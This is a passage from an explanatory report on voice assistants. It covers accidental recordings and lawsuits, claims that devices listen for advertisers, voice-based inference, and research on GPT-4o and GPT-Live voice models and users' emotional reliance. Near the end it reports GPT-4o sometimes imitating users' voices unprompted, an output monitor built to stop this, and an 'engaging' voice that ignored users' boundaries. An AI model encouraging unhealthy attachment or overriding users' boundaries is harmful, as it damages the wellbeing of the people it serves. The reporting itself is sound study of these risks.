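Amazon argued that it had not intercepted anything intentionally. In the ordinary sense of the word that seems obvious, because nobody at Amazon chose to record the couple in the kitchen. But Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about one recording in every hundred was accidental, which put it in a different position from someone who leaves a phone recording by mistake. Lasnik left it to a jury to decide whether such recordings are intentional.

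Amazon's own figures, from evidence in the same case, were one to three accidental activations per device per month, close to the low end of outside estimates. According to an Amazon document, a device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and wrongly accepts a sound about once in a million decisions. Amazon declined to describe this publicly as "very rare", because most customers would eventually experience it. The 2019 reviewers encountered accidental recordings far more often, as many as 100 a day at Amazon and about 15 per cent of the clips VRT heard. Reviewers may have received a disproportionate share of the difficult recordings, and the companies may not have recognised every mistake.

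Even an accidental recording may fall outside Washington's law if it contains only noise or a few words without context. Lasnik said each recording would have to be analyzed individually to decide this. For a similar reason, he had already refused to let the unregistered residents sue as a class. Each would have to show what they knew and what the device had captured.

### Children and police

Children cannot consent for themselves. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google Assistant did not distinguish between children's and adults' voices, and that one of the plaintiffs in the American case against Google was a minor without a Google account. The plaintiffs argued that no agreement with Google could cover the child. In a case about Alexa, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that children did not have to take their claims to private arbitration merely because their parents had accepted Amazon's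 terms.

American law on children's data is stricter than the law for adults. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, companies must notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and must delete it if the parents ask. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts when parents asked for deletion. The FTC thought Amazon had a commercial reason to keep this data, since children speak differently from adults and their recordings help train Alexa to understand them.

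Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and denied breaking the law. The settlement also required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. That restriction probably matters more to a company of Amazon's size than the money.

Unlike the FTC, the private plaintiffs in Seattle had to identify a particular family that had suffered a loss. Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had failed to honour customers' deletion requests and had misled them about keeping transcripts. He still dismissed that part of the plaintiffs' claim because none of them said they had tried to delete anything.

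Police with a warrant do not need anyone's consent to obtain recordings. In November 2015 Victor Collins died in a hot tub at the home of James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder and sought recordings from his Echo. Amazon handed over account information but resisted giving up the audio, arguing that the First Amendment protected both a user's requests and Alexa's answers. No court ruled on that argument. In March 2017 Bates agreed to the release, Amazon supplied the recordings, and prosecutors dropped the charge that November.

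Bates gave permission as the account holder. If the Echo had recorded anything his guests said that night, his permission released their words too.

### The European approach

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal justification for each purpose for which it uses personal data. Consent is one of several possible justifications, and legality does not depend on how many participants agreed to a recording. A user's agreement that Google may process a question to answer it does not settle whether a contractor may later listen to it.

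On 1 August 2019, three weeks after VRT's report, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened proceedings to ban Google's staff and contractors from reviewing recordings for three months. Google's main European regulator was in Ireland, so Hamburg would not normally have led such a case. It used an emergency provision of the GDPR that lets other national authorities act for up to three months when people's rights are at urgent risk. Google had already stopped the reviews, and promised not to resume them anywhere in the European Union for at least three months.

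The action was quick and did not depend on anyone proving damage, but it was temporary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out more general rules in its 2021 guidelines on virtual voice assistants. Under the guidelines, companies should inform registered users, unregistered users and "accidental users", meaning people who do not realise that they are speaking to an assistant.

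The Board did not accept a mistaken activation as consent. It wanted companies to delete any speech they discovered they had collected by accident, unless they had a valid legal basis for each use of it. It also doubted that the contract to provide an assistant could alone justify using people's recordings to improve the software, since the assistant can answer a question without keeping it for training.

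A European guest recorded by accident would therefore have a simpler argument than an American one, because the European would not need to show that the company intended to record them or that the recording amounted to a conversation. But the guidelines are advice on how regulators read the law, and accidental users can't complain about recordings they never learn of.

### What the settlements paid

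The first American complaint in Lopez v. Apple came in August 2019, within weeks of the Guardian's report. In a settlement that became public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million while denying the allegations. Americans who had bought a Siri device between September 2014 and December 2024 could claim up to $20 per device. Even before legal fees, the fund could pay $20 each on only 4.75 million devices, and Apple sold many times that number over the decade.

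The case against Google began on 25 July 2019, fifteen days after VRT's report. Both sides filed a $68 million settlement in San Jose on 23 January 2026. Google denied wrongdoing and settled to avoid the risk, cost and uncertainty of litigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

The claims administrator estimated that a buyer of one device would receive between $18 and $56. Payments can be that large only if very few people claim. After lawyers' fees of $22.7 million, their expenses of about $1 million and administration costs of about $1.7 million, about $42.6 million of the fund remains. Coverage of the case often mentions a class of 30 million people, a figure from the litigation that appears in Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. If all of them claimed, each would get about $1.42. The settlement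 covers more people, about 60 million buyers according to PPC Land.

| Size of the class | Share who claim if each gets $18 | Share who claim if each gets $56 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million buyers | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| 60 million buyers | 3.9% | 1.3% |

These percentages are upper limits because they leave out another group that shares the fund. About 266 million people were eligible because Google Assistant had recorded them by accident or Google had disclosed their recordings to outside reviewers. Many buyers presumably belonged to this group too. The administrator expected 1 to 2 per cent of those eligible to claim.

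About 1.49 million people filed claims, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. They make up roughly half of one per cent of the people covered. The average payment would be about $29, though the money is not split equally. Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, gives the administrator's later estimate of $32 to $80 per device.

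The formula for dividing the money favours buyers. Buyers get four points per device, for up to three devices, while someone Google Assistant recorded by accident gets one point. A flatmate whose private conversation went to a contractor therefore receives a quarter as much as someone who bought one speaker and was never recorded.

The lawyers' reason was that the buyers had the stronger case. In December 2022 Judge Beth Labson Freeman had let the buyers sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair business practices, but had not let people with privacy claims sue as a class. The buyers all had much the same deal with Google, while the privacy claims varied from person to person, as they did in Seattle. California's penalty of $5,000 per violation could have come to $5 billion if a million Californians had each proved one illegal recording. Google never faced a claim of that size at trial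 because there was no privacy class.

Freeman gave final approval on 13 October 2026. She granted the lawyers their full one-third share, halved the awards to the four named plaintiffs to $5,000 each and overruled seven objections. When Rijo reported the ruling, the lawyers still had to submit a proposed final judgment, and nobody would receive any money until the court entered it.

No jury heard the evidence against Apple or Google, so neither settlement is a finding that the company broke the law. A company may also pay to end a case it expects to win, and the size of the payment is a poor guide to whether it broke the law. Lawyers for Google's customers said the settlement came to between 15 and 57 per cent of the damages they might have recovered, which puts those damages between about $120 million and $449 million. Google disputed their estimates.

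The basic facts do not depend on the settlements. Google acknowledged in 2019 that its assistant sometimes activated by mistake and that reviewers listened to a sample of recordings. Apple suspended its review programme and apologised. The cases ended without establishing how many private conversations the companies had captured, whether those recordings were illegal, or whether any of the speech was used to choose advertisements, which many plaintiffs believed.

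### Cases still open

In July 2025 Lasnik allowed registered Alexa users across the country, tens of millions of people according to ConsumerAffairs, to sue Amazon together in the Seattle case over a claim that it had deceived them. He dismissed that claim in March 2026, which made the case much smaller. He found that Amazon had told customers about accidental activations and about the fraction of a second of audio it sends from before the wake word.

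Lasnik assumed that Amazon might have misled people before 2019 about keeping accidental recordings. But the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that they had read the documents in question, so those documents could not have caused them any loss. Yet the documents still counted as disclosure where they were accurate, even if customers hadn't read them. Each conclusion follows from the legal test that applies to it, but together they make it very hard for ordinary customers to win, since hardly anyone reads the terms.

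The customers asked Lasnik in April to reinstate the claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clear the disclosures were. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the last development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Three unregistered residents, including Tesoriero, can still pursue wiretap claims over accidental recordings, but only on their own behalf.

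A separate case in Illinois concerns the voice profiles that let Alexa recognise who is speaking. Illinois law requires companies to get written permission before they collect biometric data such as voiceprints. A federal judge has certified a class of roughly 1.2 million Alexa users, according to Top Class Actions (2026). As of early October 2026 the two sides had not settled, and they planned to meet a mediator on 29 October, according to an updated version of Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025). This class was easier to define than one of people recorded by accident, because Amazon either created a voiceprint for someone or did not.

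Apple faces a criminal investigation in France. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint in February 2025 based on Le Bonniec's testimony. He had analysed Siri recordings in 2019 for Globe Technical Services, an Apple subcontractor in Ireland, and said they could reveal intimate moments and be used to identify people. The complaint also led to a French class action, according to a report quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported that the Paris prosecutor had passed the case to the national cybercrime office by October.

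The investigation was at an early stage then, and there is no published outcome. According to SC Media, Apple told reporters that it had never used Siri data to create marketing profiles. This addresses the fear about advertising but not the complaint about people listening. Le Bonniec wants the investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them.

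## Listening for advertisers, 2016 to 2026

Some of the people who sued Apple over Siri's recordings also complained about advertisements. According to Scientific American, plaintiffs said they saw ads for Air Jordan sneakers or the restaurant chain Olive Garden after talking about them, and another reported seeing an ad for an operation after discussing it privately with a doctor. Apple denied the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on them.

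In a 2019 survey, 55 per cent of Americans believed that their phones listened to them to collect data for targeted advertising, and in a 2023 poll the figure was above 60 per cent. Two thirds of British adults in a 2021 poll had noticed an advertisement that they thought reflected a recent conversation.

The belief that devices listen for advertisers combines three claims that need different evidence. The most alarming is that phones and speakers secretly record all the time and that advertisers get the results. A much more modest claim is that companies choose advertisements using what people deliberately ask an assistant. A third possibility is that companies use accidental recordings for advertising.

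### Secret recording by phone apps

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), the largest test of secret recording, covered 17,260 Android apps from Google's store and three Chinese stores. About 44 per cent of the apps asked for permission to record audio. The team chose 9,100 apps that seemed more likely to leak recordings or images and ran them on real phones. A program tapped and swiped at random for up to 16 minutes per app, while the team decrypted the phone's traffic and searched it for sound, picture and video files.

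The researchers found no app that uploaded audio. They found 21 cases of apps sending out images or video, and counted 12 of these as privacy leaks. GoPuff, a delivery app, recorded the user's screen from the moment it opened and sent the video to an analytics company. Android required no permission for this. The method could therefore detect covert recording, although few people worry about the kind it found.

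The study had important gaps, though news headlines treated it as a refutation of eavesdropping. The team did not test iPhones, could not get past login screens and did not examine what apps sent while running in the background. The most serious gap was that a search for audio files would miss speech sent as text. Two voice assistant apps, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the words. Ten minutes of conversation at 130 words a minute comes to 1,300 words, or about 8 kilobytes of text. More than 80 per cent of the transmissions in the study were smaller than 10 kilobytes, so a transcript would have looked like ordinary traffic.

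Kröger and Raschke (2019), in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, argued that nobody had disproved the suspicion that phones listen in for advertisers. Users who give an app access to the microphone usually cannot tell what it records or why. Code from advertising and analytics companies inside the app gets the same access, and the app's developer may not know what that code does.

The usual objection is that constant recording would need too much battery power, storage and computing. Kröger and Raschke replied that an eavesdropper could avoid most of this by listening for a few words such as "love" or "enjoyed" and analysing only the speech around them. An inventor had already patented this method for targeted advertising. They also pointed out that several hundred apps were already using microphones to track people for marketing, often without properly telling them. These apps listened for ultrasonic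 signals that companies had hidden in television commercials or played in shops. The signals identified the commercial or shop, so the apps did not need to understand speech.

Kröger and Raschke also considered the phone's motion sensors, which apps could read without permission. In experiments, researchers had used these sensors to recognise a few spoken words, mostly played through loudspeakers, so the results give little reason to worry about ordinary conversation.

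Kröger and Raschke acknowledged that there was no evidence of large-scale eavesdropping for advertising and declined to estimate how likely it was. They showed that a careful eavesdropper might have escaped detection in 2019, but that is no reason to think one existed. A scheme covering millions of phones would also need engineers, advertisers and sales staff to keep quiet for years, and Amazon, Google and Apple could not keep their much smaller human review programmes secret. The evidence against constant recording is stronger for smart speakers, because Schönherr and colleagues could read an Echo's encrypted traffic.

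### A company that claimed to do it

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American radio and television company, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. According to Gizmodo, its website announced, "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You." Cox promised each business weekly lists of people within 10 or 20 miles who had talked about needing its product, for example by complaining that their air conditioning was about to fail.

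The FTC's *Complaint* quotes more of the sales material, including the line "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Cox reasoned that phones must always be listening, because otherwise they could not respond to "Hey Siri". The microphone is always listening, but Cox used this to suggest that conversations reached advertisers. When customers were sceptical, its staff named Alexa, Google and Samsung among 570 supposed sources of data. They also said people had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps and devices.

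The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls suspecting in September 2024 that "active listening" was a fancy name for ordinary targeting. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of lists of email addresses, which Cox bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. It also alleged that the people on the lists lived all over the country, with only a fraction of them near the business that had paid.

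The FTC announced its case on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), and made the settlement final in August. Cox must pay $880,000, and two marketing firms that worked with it must pay $25,000 each. The money is for the businesses that bought the service. Cox did not admit wrongdoing and said its local marketing team had relied on a supplier's materials, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The order bars Cox from misrepresenting its use of voice data and generally lasts 20 years.

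The FTC also rejected Cox's argument about consent. In its view, clicking through compulsory terms of service does not count as opting in to the use of voice data from inside the home. Active Listening would therefore have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised.

The Cox case is good evidence that advertisers could not simply buy overheard conversations, because Cox had customers willing to pay for them and supplied email lists instead. But Google and Amazon run their own advertising businesses, so they could use what they hear without selling it.

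### Advertising based on requests

There is better evidence that companies use people's deliberate requests to target ads. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) created nine imaginary Alexa users, each with a new Amazon account, an Echo and a different interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. For each user, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and used a synthetic voice to speak each skill's sample commands. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but no skills or commands.

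The researchers then used browsers logged in to these accounts to visit websites where advertisers bid for space. On some sites the auction runs partly in the visitor's browser, so they could read the bids, which are prices per thousand views. They assumed that advertisers bid more for people they know something about. They visited the same sites from all ten accounts at the same time, repeated this 25 times, and compared only advertising spaces that loaded for every account.

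| Imaginary user | Median bid | Mean bid | Significantly above the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Navigation and trip planning | 0.099 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No |
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | |

Six of the nine users attracted significantly higher bids than the control, after a correction for the nine comparisons. News coverage focused on the claim that bids were up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the highest bids for the health user with the control's average bid. Overall, the health user's bids were not significantly higher than the control's. The median bids were roughly two to five times the control's.

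With only one control account, an unusually unattractive control could have made all nine users look valuable. But the team also collected bids after installing the skills and before speaking to them. Those bids showed no discernible difference between the accounts, and the gap appeared only after the commands.

Amazon's files provide more direct evidence. The researchers requested the data Amazon held on each account, and for three of the nine users it listed advertising interests. The fashion user's interests included "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". The advertisements shown to users were weaker evidence, though only the health user, whose skills included one about air quality, saw an advertisement for a dehumidifier.

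Amazon conceded that buying paper towels or playing a song through Alexa may influence the ads it places on its own and other websites, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*. It called many of the researchers' conclusions inaccurate or speculative, and denied sharing Alexa requests with advertising networks.

Iqbal and colleagues found 41 advertisers matching their browser cookies, small files that identify a visitor, with Amazon's. Cookie matching can help companies combine what they know about a person, but the team could not see what passed between the companies' servers and did not observe Amazon handing over any requests. It was also unclear whether the skills' outside developers played a part in the targeting. Few skills contacted any advertising or tracking service directly, which suggests that Amazon did most of the targeting.

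Before the audit, Amazon had told customers that it did not use voice recordings to target advertisements, in a statement that Iqbal (2023) quotes in a presentation. That could be true of the audio even if Amazon used its records of what people had asked for. After the researchers published their draft, Amazon changed two of its Alexa pages to disclose that it uses people's interactions with Alexa for advertising. A class action followed in June 2022, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022).

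Some of the same researchers later tested the assistants without any skills. In *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues put 24,530 questions to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri over 20 months. They asked about luxury goods, for example, to see whether each company would label the account "high income". Then they used their legal right to request the data. Apple had attached no labels to the Siri accounts. Google and Amazon had labelled their accounts, though the labels could take days or weeks to appear.

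Google's labels were often unreliable. Google labeled some accounts before anyone had used them, and the same questions produced different labels at different times. An advertisement that seems unprompted may therefore reflect a wrong guess about the user.

### Advertising based on accidental recordings

An accidental recording could influence advertising in the same way as a deliberate request, for instance if the assistant played a song nobody had asked for. Amazon says it may use records of songs played to inform advertisements, and it has not said that it excludes songs played by mistake.

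The lawsuits produced little evidence that this happens. The plaintiffs in the Apple case offered coincidences. In the Seattle case, according to Law360, Amazon argued that years of evidence-gathering had shown that it never exploited audio from the plaintiffs' accidental activations and that nobody had reviewed that audio. This is Amazon's own account, and it covers only the people who sued.

Accidental recordings are also too short and rare to explain how often people notice matching advertisements. Dubois and colleagues measured up to 0.38 accidental activations an hour from a HomePod near a television. If each lasted a generous ten seconds, the speaker would record 3.8 seconds an hour, or about 0.1% of the time. With Amazon's own estimate of one to three activations a month, the share would be far smaller.

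### How coincidence produces striking matches

Suppose a person sees 50 advertisements a day, mentions two products a day in conversation, and notices a match if an advertisement for one of those products appears within two days. Suppose also that advertisers promote 10,000 products equally often. These are round numbers for illustration.

Each product mentioned could then appear in any of 100 advertisements, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being for that product. With two products mentioned a day, the expected number of matches is 2 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.02 a day, or 7.3 a year. If matches occur independently, the chance of a year without a match is e^(−7.3), which is less than one in a thousand.

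| Assumption | Expected matches a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 products, advertisements at random | 7.3 | More than 99.9% |
| 100,000 products, advertisements at random | 0.73 | 52% |
| 100,000 products, with those the person mentions ten times likelier to appear | 7.3 | More than 99.9% |

The second row divides the market more finely, so that a match means a specific model of running shoe rather than running shoes in general. Matches become much rarer, but about half of all people would still experience one within a year. Real advertisers promote popular products more often, and people also talk about those products more, which would raise all three figures.

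The last row of the table covers ordinary tracking. Someone talking about a new sofa has often already looked at sofas online, and advertisers can use that browsing without listening to the conversation. Pan and colleagues found code from Facebook in 48 per cent of the apps they studied. Companies can also link devices that share an internet connection, so a search by one flatmate might affect the advertisements another sees. Some conversations may begin because the speaker saw an advertisement and then forgot it.

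Many people who report matches insist that they had never searched for the product and that it did not suit them. Tracking is a poor explanation for those cases, but chance and wrong labels can still produce them. Scientific American also cites confirmation bias, in which people ignore thousands of irrelevant advertisements and remember the one that matched.

Home experiments rarely show whether an advertisement would have appeared anyway. A Vice journalist spent five days talking near a phone about going back to university and needing cheap shirts, and then saw advertisements for both on Facebook. A writer at Gizmodo replied that Facebook often showed advertisements for shirts anyway. In a fairer test, the experimenter would list unusual products and talk about a randomly chosen half of them near the phone. Someone who did not know which products had been chosen would then count the advertisements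 for each product on the list.

### What a voice gives away besides words

All the evidence so far concerns what people say, but a recording also contains information about the speaker, including clues to identity, age, gender, ethnicity, emotional state and health. Pitch depends partly on the vocal cords, and the shape of the throat and mouth gives each voice its own resonance. Researchers have also used the sound of breathing to recognise people.

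Neither audit of the assistants tested whether companies use these clues. Iqbal and colleagues used a synthetic voice, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the voice as neutral as possible so that only the questions would differ. Iqbal and colleagues note that Amazon has patented using voice recordings to target advertisements, though a patent is not evidence that the company does so.

Recognising a known speaker is already a commercial feature, as in Apple's check for the owner's voice. Identifying a stranger is harder because the software has to compare the voice with recordings of many others. Guessing a speaker's age group or gender requires no such recordings, which is why Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureSense*, regard it as an easier attack.

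The overall accuracy of such guesses is hard to judge. Chhaglani and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of how much a recording reveals about a speaker's traits, which makes studies hard to compare. The usual laboratory scores can also mislead. Software that detects an illness from the voice might be right 90 per cent of the time, both for people who have the illness and for people who don't. If 2 per cent of speakers have it, the software will flag 1.8 per cent of speakers correctly and 9.8 per cent wrongly, so only about 16 per cent of the people it flags will be ill.

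An advertiser might pay for that result even though a doctor could not rely on it alone. People in the flagged group would be nearly eight times as likely to have the illness as the general public, and showing the advertisement to healthy people would cost the advertiser little. Weak inferences are therefore more useful for marketing than their error rates suggest, but most of the people flagged would be wrongly labelled.

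Most earlier methods of protecting privacy in sound recordings hide the words by deleting speech, sampling the sound too coarsely for anyone to understand it, or removing the frequencies that carry most of speech. Chhaglani and colleagues found that software could still infer age, gender and ethnicity from the remaining sound.

FeatureSense, their alternative, gives apps not the recording but measurements of the sound, such as its loudness, how often its wave crosses zero, and how much it resembles noise rather than a musical tone. These are often enough to tell a siren from a cough but reveal relatively little about who is speaking. A program selects the measurements for each task, balancing accuracy against privacy and the amount of computing required.

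The researchers report that FeatureSense leaked 60.6 per cent less information about speakers than existing techniques. It still identified environmental sounds with 81 to 97 per cent accuracy on three standard collections. It took about 10 milliseconds to process half a second of audio, which is fast enough for a microphone that is always on.

The reduction is relative, so some information about the speaker still gets through. The method also works only for tasks that don't involve speech, such as detecting coughs or alarms, while a voice assistant needs the words. An assistant could transcribe speech on the device and delete the audio. The company would then not receive the speaker's voice, but it would still receive the words, which are the part of the conversation that advertisers find easiest to use.

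## Voices that sound like people, 2024 to 2026

An assistant that converts speech to text before processing it loses the speaker's tone of voice. This can protect privacy, but it makes conversation stilted. In ChatGPT's first voice feature, a speech recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. OpenAI acknowledged that the language model, which received only text, could not pick up tone, background noise or a second speaker, and could not laugh, sing or express emotion. Users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for an answer from GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds from GPT-4.

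On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in and produces sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested them, gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about as fast as people answer each other. How a user speaks can now affect the reply, and the model can vary its own tone.

Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature built on GPT-4o, still took turns. A small program called a turn detector decided when the user had finished, mainly by waiting for silence. Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that guessing too early cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the assistant seem slow. Wake-word detectors face a similar trade-off.

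In July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live, which takes in sound while it is speaking, a design engineers call full-duplex. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to talk, stay silent, interrupt or pass a hard question to a larger model, and it can keep talking while the larger model works. It also produces the "mhmm" and "yeah" that people use to show they are following. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate.

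OpenAI did not invent the technique. The research lab Kyutai released a full-duplex speech model called Moshi in 2024, and Google's Gemini Live also offers continuous conversation, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Before the launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of live ChatGPT voice conversations to the old system and the new one at once. Users heard only the old one. This is a common way to test software under load, but it means a system that users don't hear may also be processing what they say.

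### Whose voice it is

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky, one of five that ChatGPT offered at the time. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI assistant a man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. According to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024), Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and she had declined. OpenAI withdrew Sky a week after the demonstration.

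Altman said that the company had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's and had cast another actor before approaching her. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would not name the actor, for privacy reasons. OpenAI later updated *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) with a timeline that includes Altman's first contact with Johansson.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could have cast Sky first and still have wanted Johansson, and a voice can resemble hers without anyone intending it. The intention hardly matters to a listener, because someone who had seen *Her* could easily hear the film's warm, attentive, similar-sounding assistant in ChatGPT.

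The system card reports that, in rare tests, GPT-4o replied in a voice like the user's own without being asked to. The older chain of models could not have done this, because its synthesiser never received the user's voice. A model that handles sound directly does receive it, and can continue in that voice by mistake.

OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o on a fixed set of approved voices and adding a program that checks the output as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice drifts from the approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false, so it would sometimes end a conversation for no reason.

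A few seconds of the current conversation can be enough for a voice assistant to imitate the user's voice. People who heard their own voice coming from a phone might well conclude that the company had built up a stock of recordings of them, but the assistant doesn't need one. As with Alexa's laughter in 2018, the fault was rare and is disturbing mainly because of how it sounds.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

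During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users speaking as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." The system card says such remarks appear benign but should be studied over longer periods. The remark is weak evidence of attachment, since a tester might say it as a joke at the end of a project, but it raised the question of whether a voice that can sound affectionate leads people to depend on it.

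Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested this in a randomised trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to a text-only version, a "neutral" voice that OpenAI had instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be responsive and expressive. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

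Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for people's starting scores and how long they used the chatbot each day. Negative numbers are better.

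| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences are statistically significant and favour voice, but they are tiny. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, and participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 would be too small to notice in any one person.

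The adjustment for time matters more than the size of the numbers. People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes and the engaging voice for 6.16. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the voices themselves probably caused the extra use, and adjusting for time removes that effect. In the table, a minute of speaking was no worse than a minute of typing, but giving someone a talking chatbot may still be harmful because the person will probably use it for longer.

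Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up worse on every measure: they were lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and had more problematic use. Among the heaviest users, the advantages of voice over text faded, and the neutral voice did worse than text on problematic use and time spent with other people.

Participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, however, so this part of the study is observational. Someone going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper from OpenAI, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so usage accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation (0.217²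 ≈ 0.047).

The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but the time of year could explain both. Of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited, 981 completed the study, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. People with the voice versions could also type to ChatGPT, which would make the comparison less clear. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers.

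One exploratory result suggests that the choice of voice may matter more than the choice between voice and text. ChatGPT spoke to some participants in a male-sounding voice and to others in a female-sounding one. Those who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16), much larger differences than any in the table. Fang and colleagues examined many characteristics this way, so some of the links they found may be due to chance.

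### Whether voice is riskier than text

Outside the trial, people who talk to ChatGPT do seem more attached to it than people who type. Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. Each classifier used a language model to check for one sign of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

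This difference did not appear in the trial, which randomly assigned people to use voice or text. If anything, people who typed showed more emotion than people who spoke. Phang and colleagues conclude that users looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, so voice itself need not have caused the difference among ordinary users.

The people in the trial who typed also revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public, and that people reading text can imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable. Privacy would also matter in a shared flat, where anyone confiding in a smart speaker has to do it aloud. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not record where people used the chatbot. But the result counts against the idea that a friendly voice gets people to reveal secrets they would not type.

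Evidence on how well synthetic voices persuade people is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift political preferences among more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Its recordings had 78 per cent of the effect of human recordings, and its live conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human ones. A week later, the AI's effects in both formats were close to zero. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of the model's voice as low and that of its text as slightly over the threshold for medium, though it tested the two with different methods. But a 2025 study by Voorveld and colleagues found that replies in synthetic speech persuaded people more than the same replies in text.

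The system card also raises the possibility that a humanlike voice makes people trust false answers more. OpenAI reported no measurement of this.

Two findings do support the claim that voice is riskier. People spend more time with it, and the engaging voice more often ignored users' boundaries, for example by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable or needed space. An automated classifier found this in 14 per cent of the engaging voice's messages, compared with 3 per cent of messages in text. Fang and colleagues think the voice may have been cutting people off. If so, the turn detector caused part of the problem, and GPT-Live may have reduced it.

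Averages can also hide a small group of people at greater risk. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. For the majority of these users, most signs of emotion appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. The signs appeared regularly among the most emotional tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over three months, most users' emotional use stayed level or fell, but for some it rose. Freire and colleagues also see more danger for people who rely on a chatbot intensively or have no one else to turn to.

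In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the safety tests for its text models, checking that the model does not encourage unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a similar test based on real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The older Advanced Voice Mode passed 88 per cent of the cases and GPT-Live passed 82 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. But OpenAI had built the test around cases that the older system handled imperfectly, which should have favoured the newer one, and GPT-Live did improve on self-harm and illegal behaviour.

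### Whether more human means more unsettling

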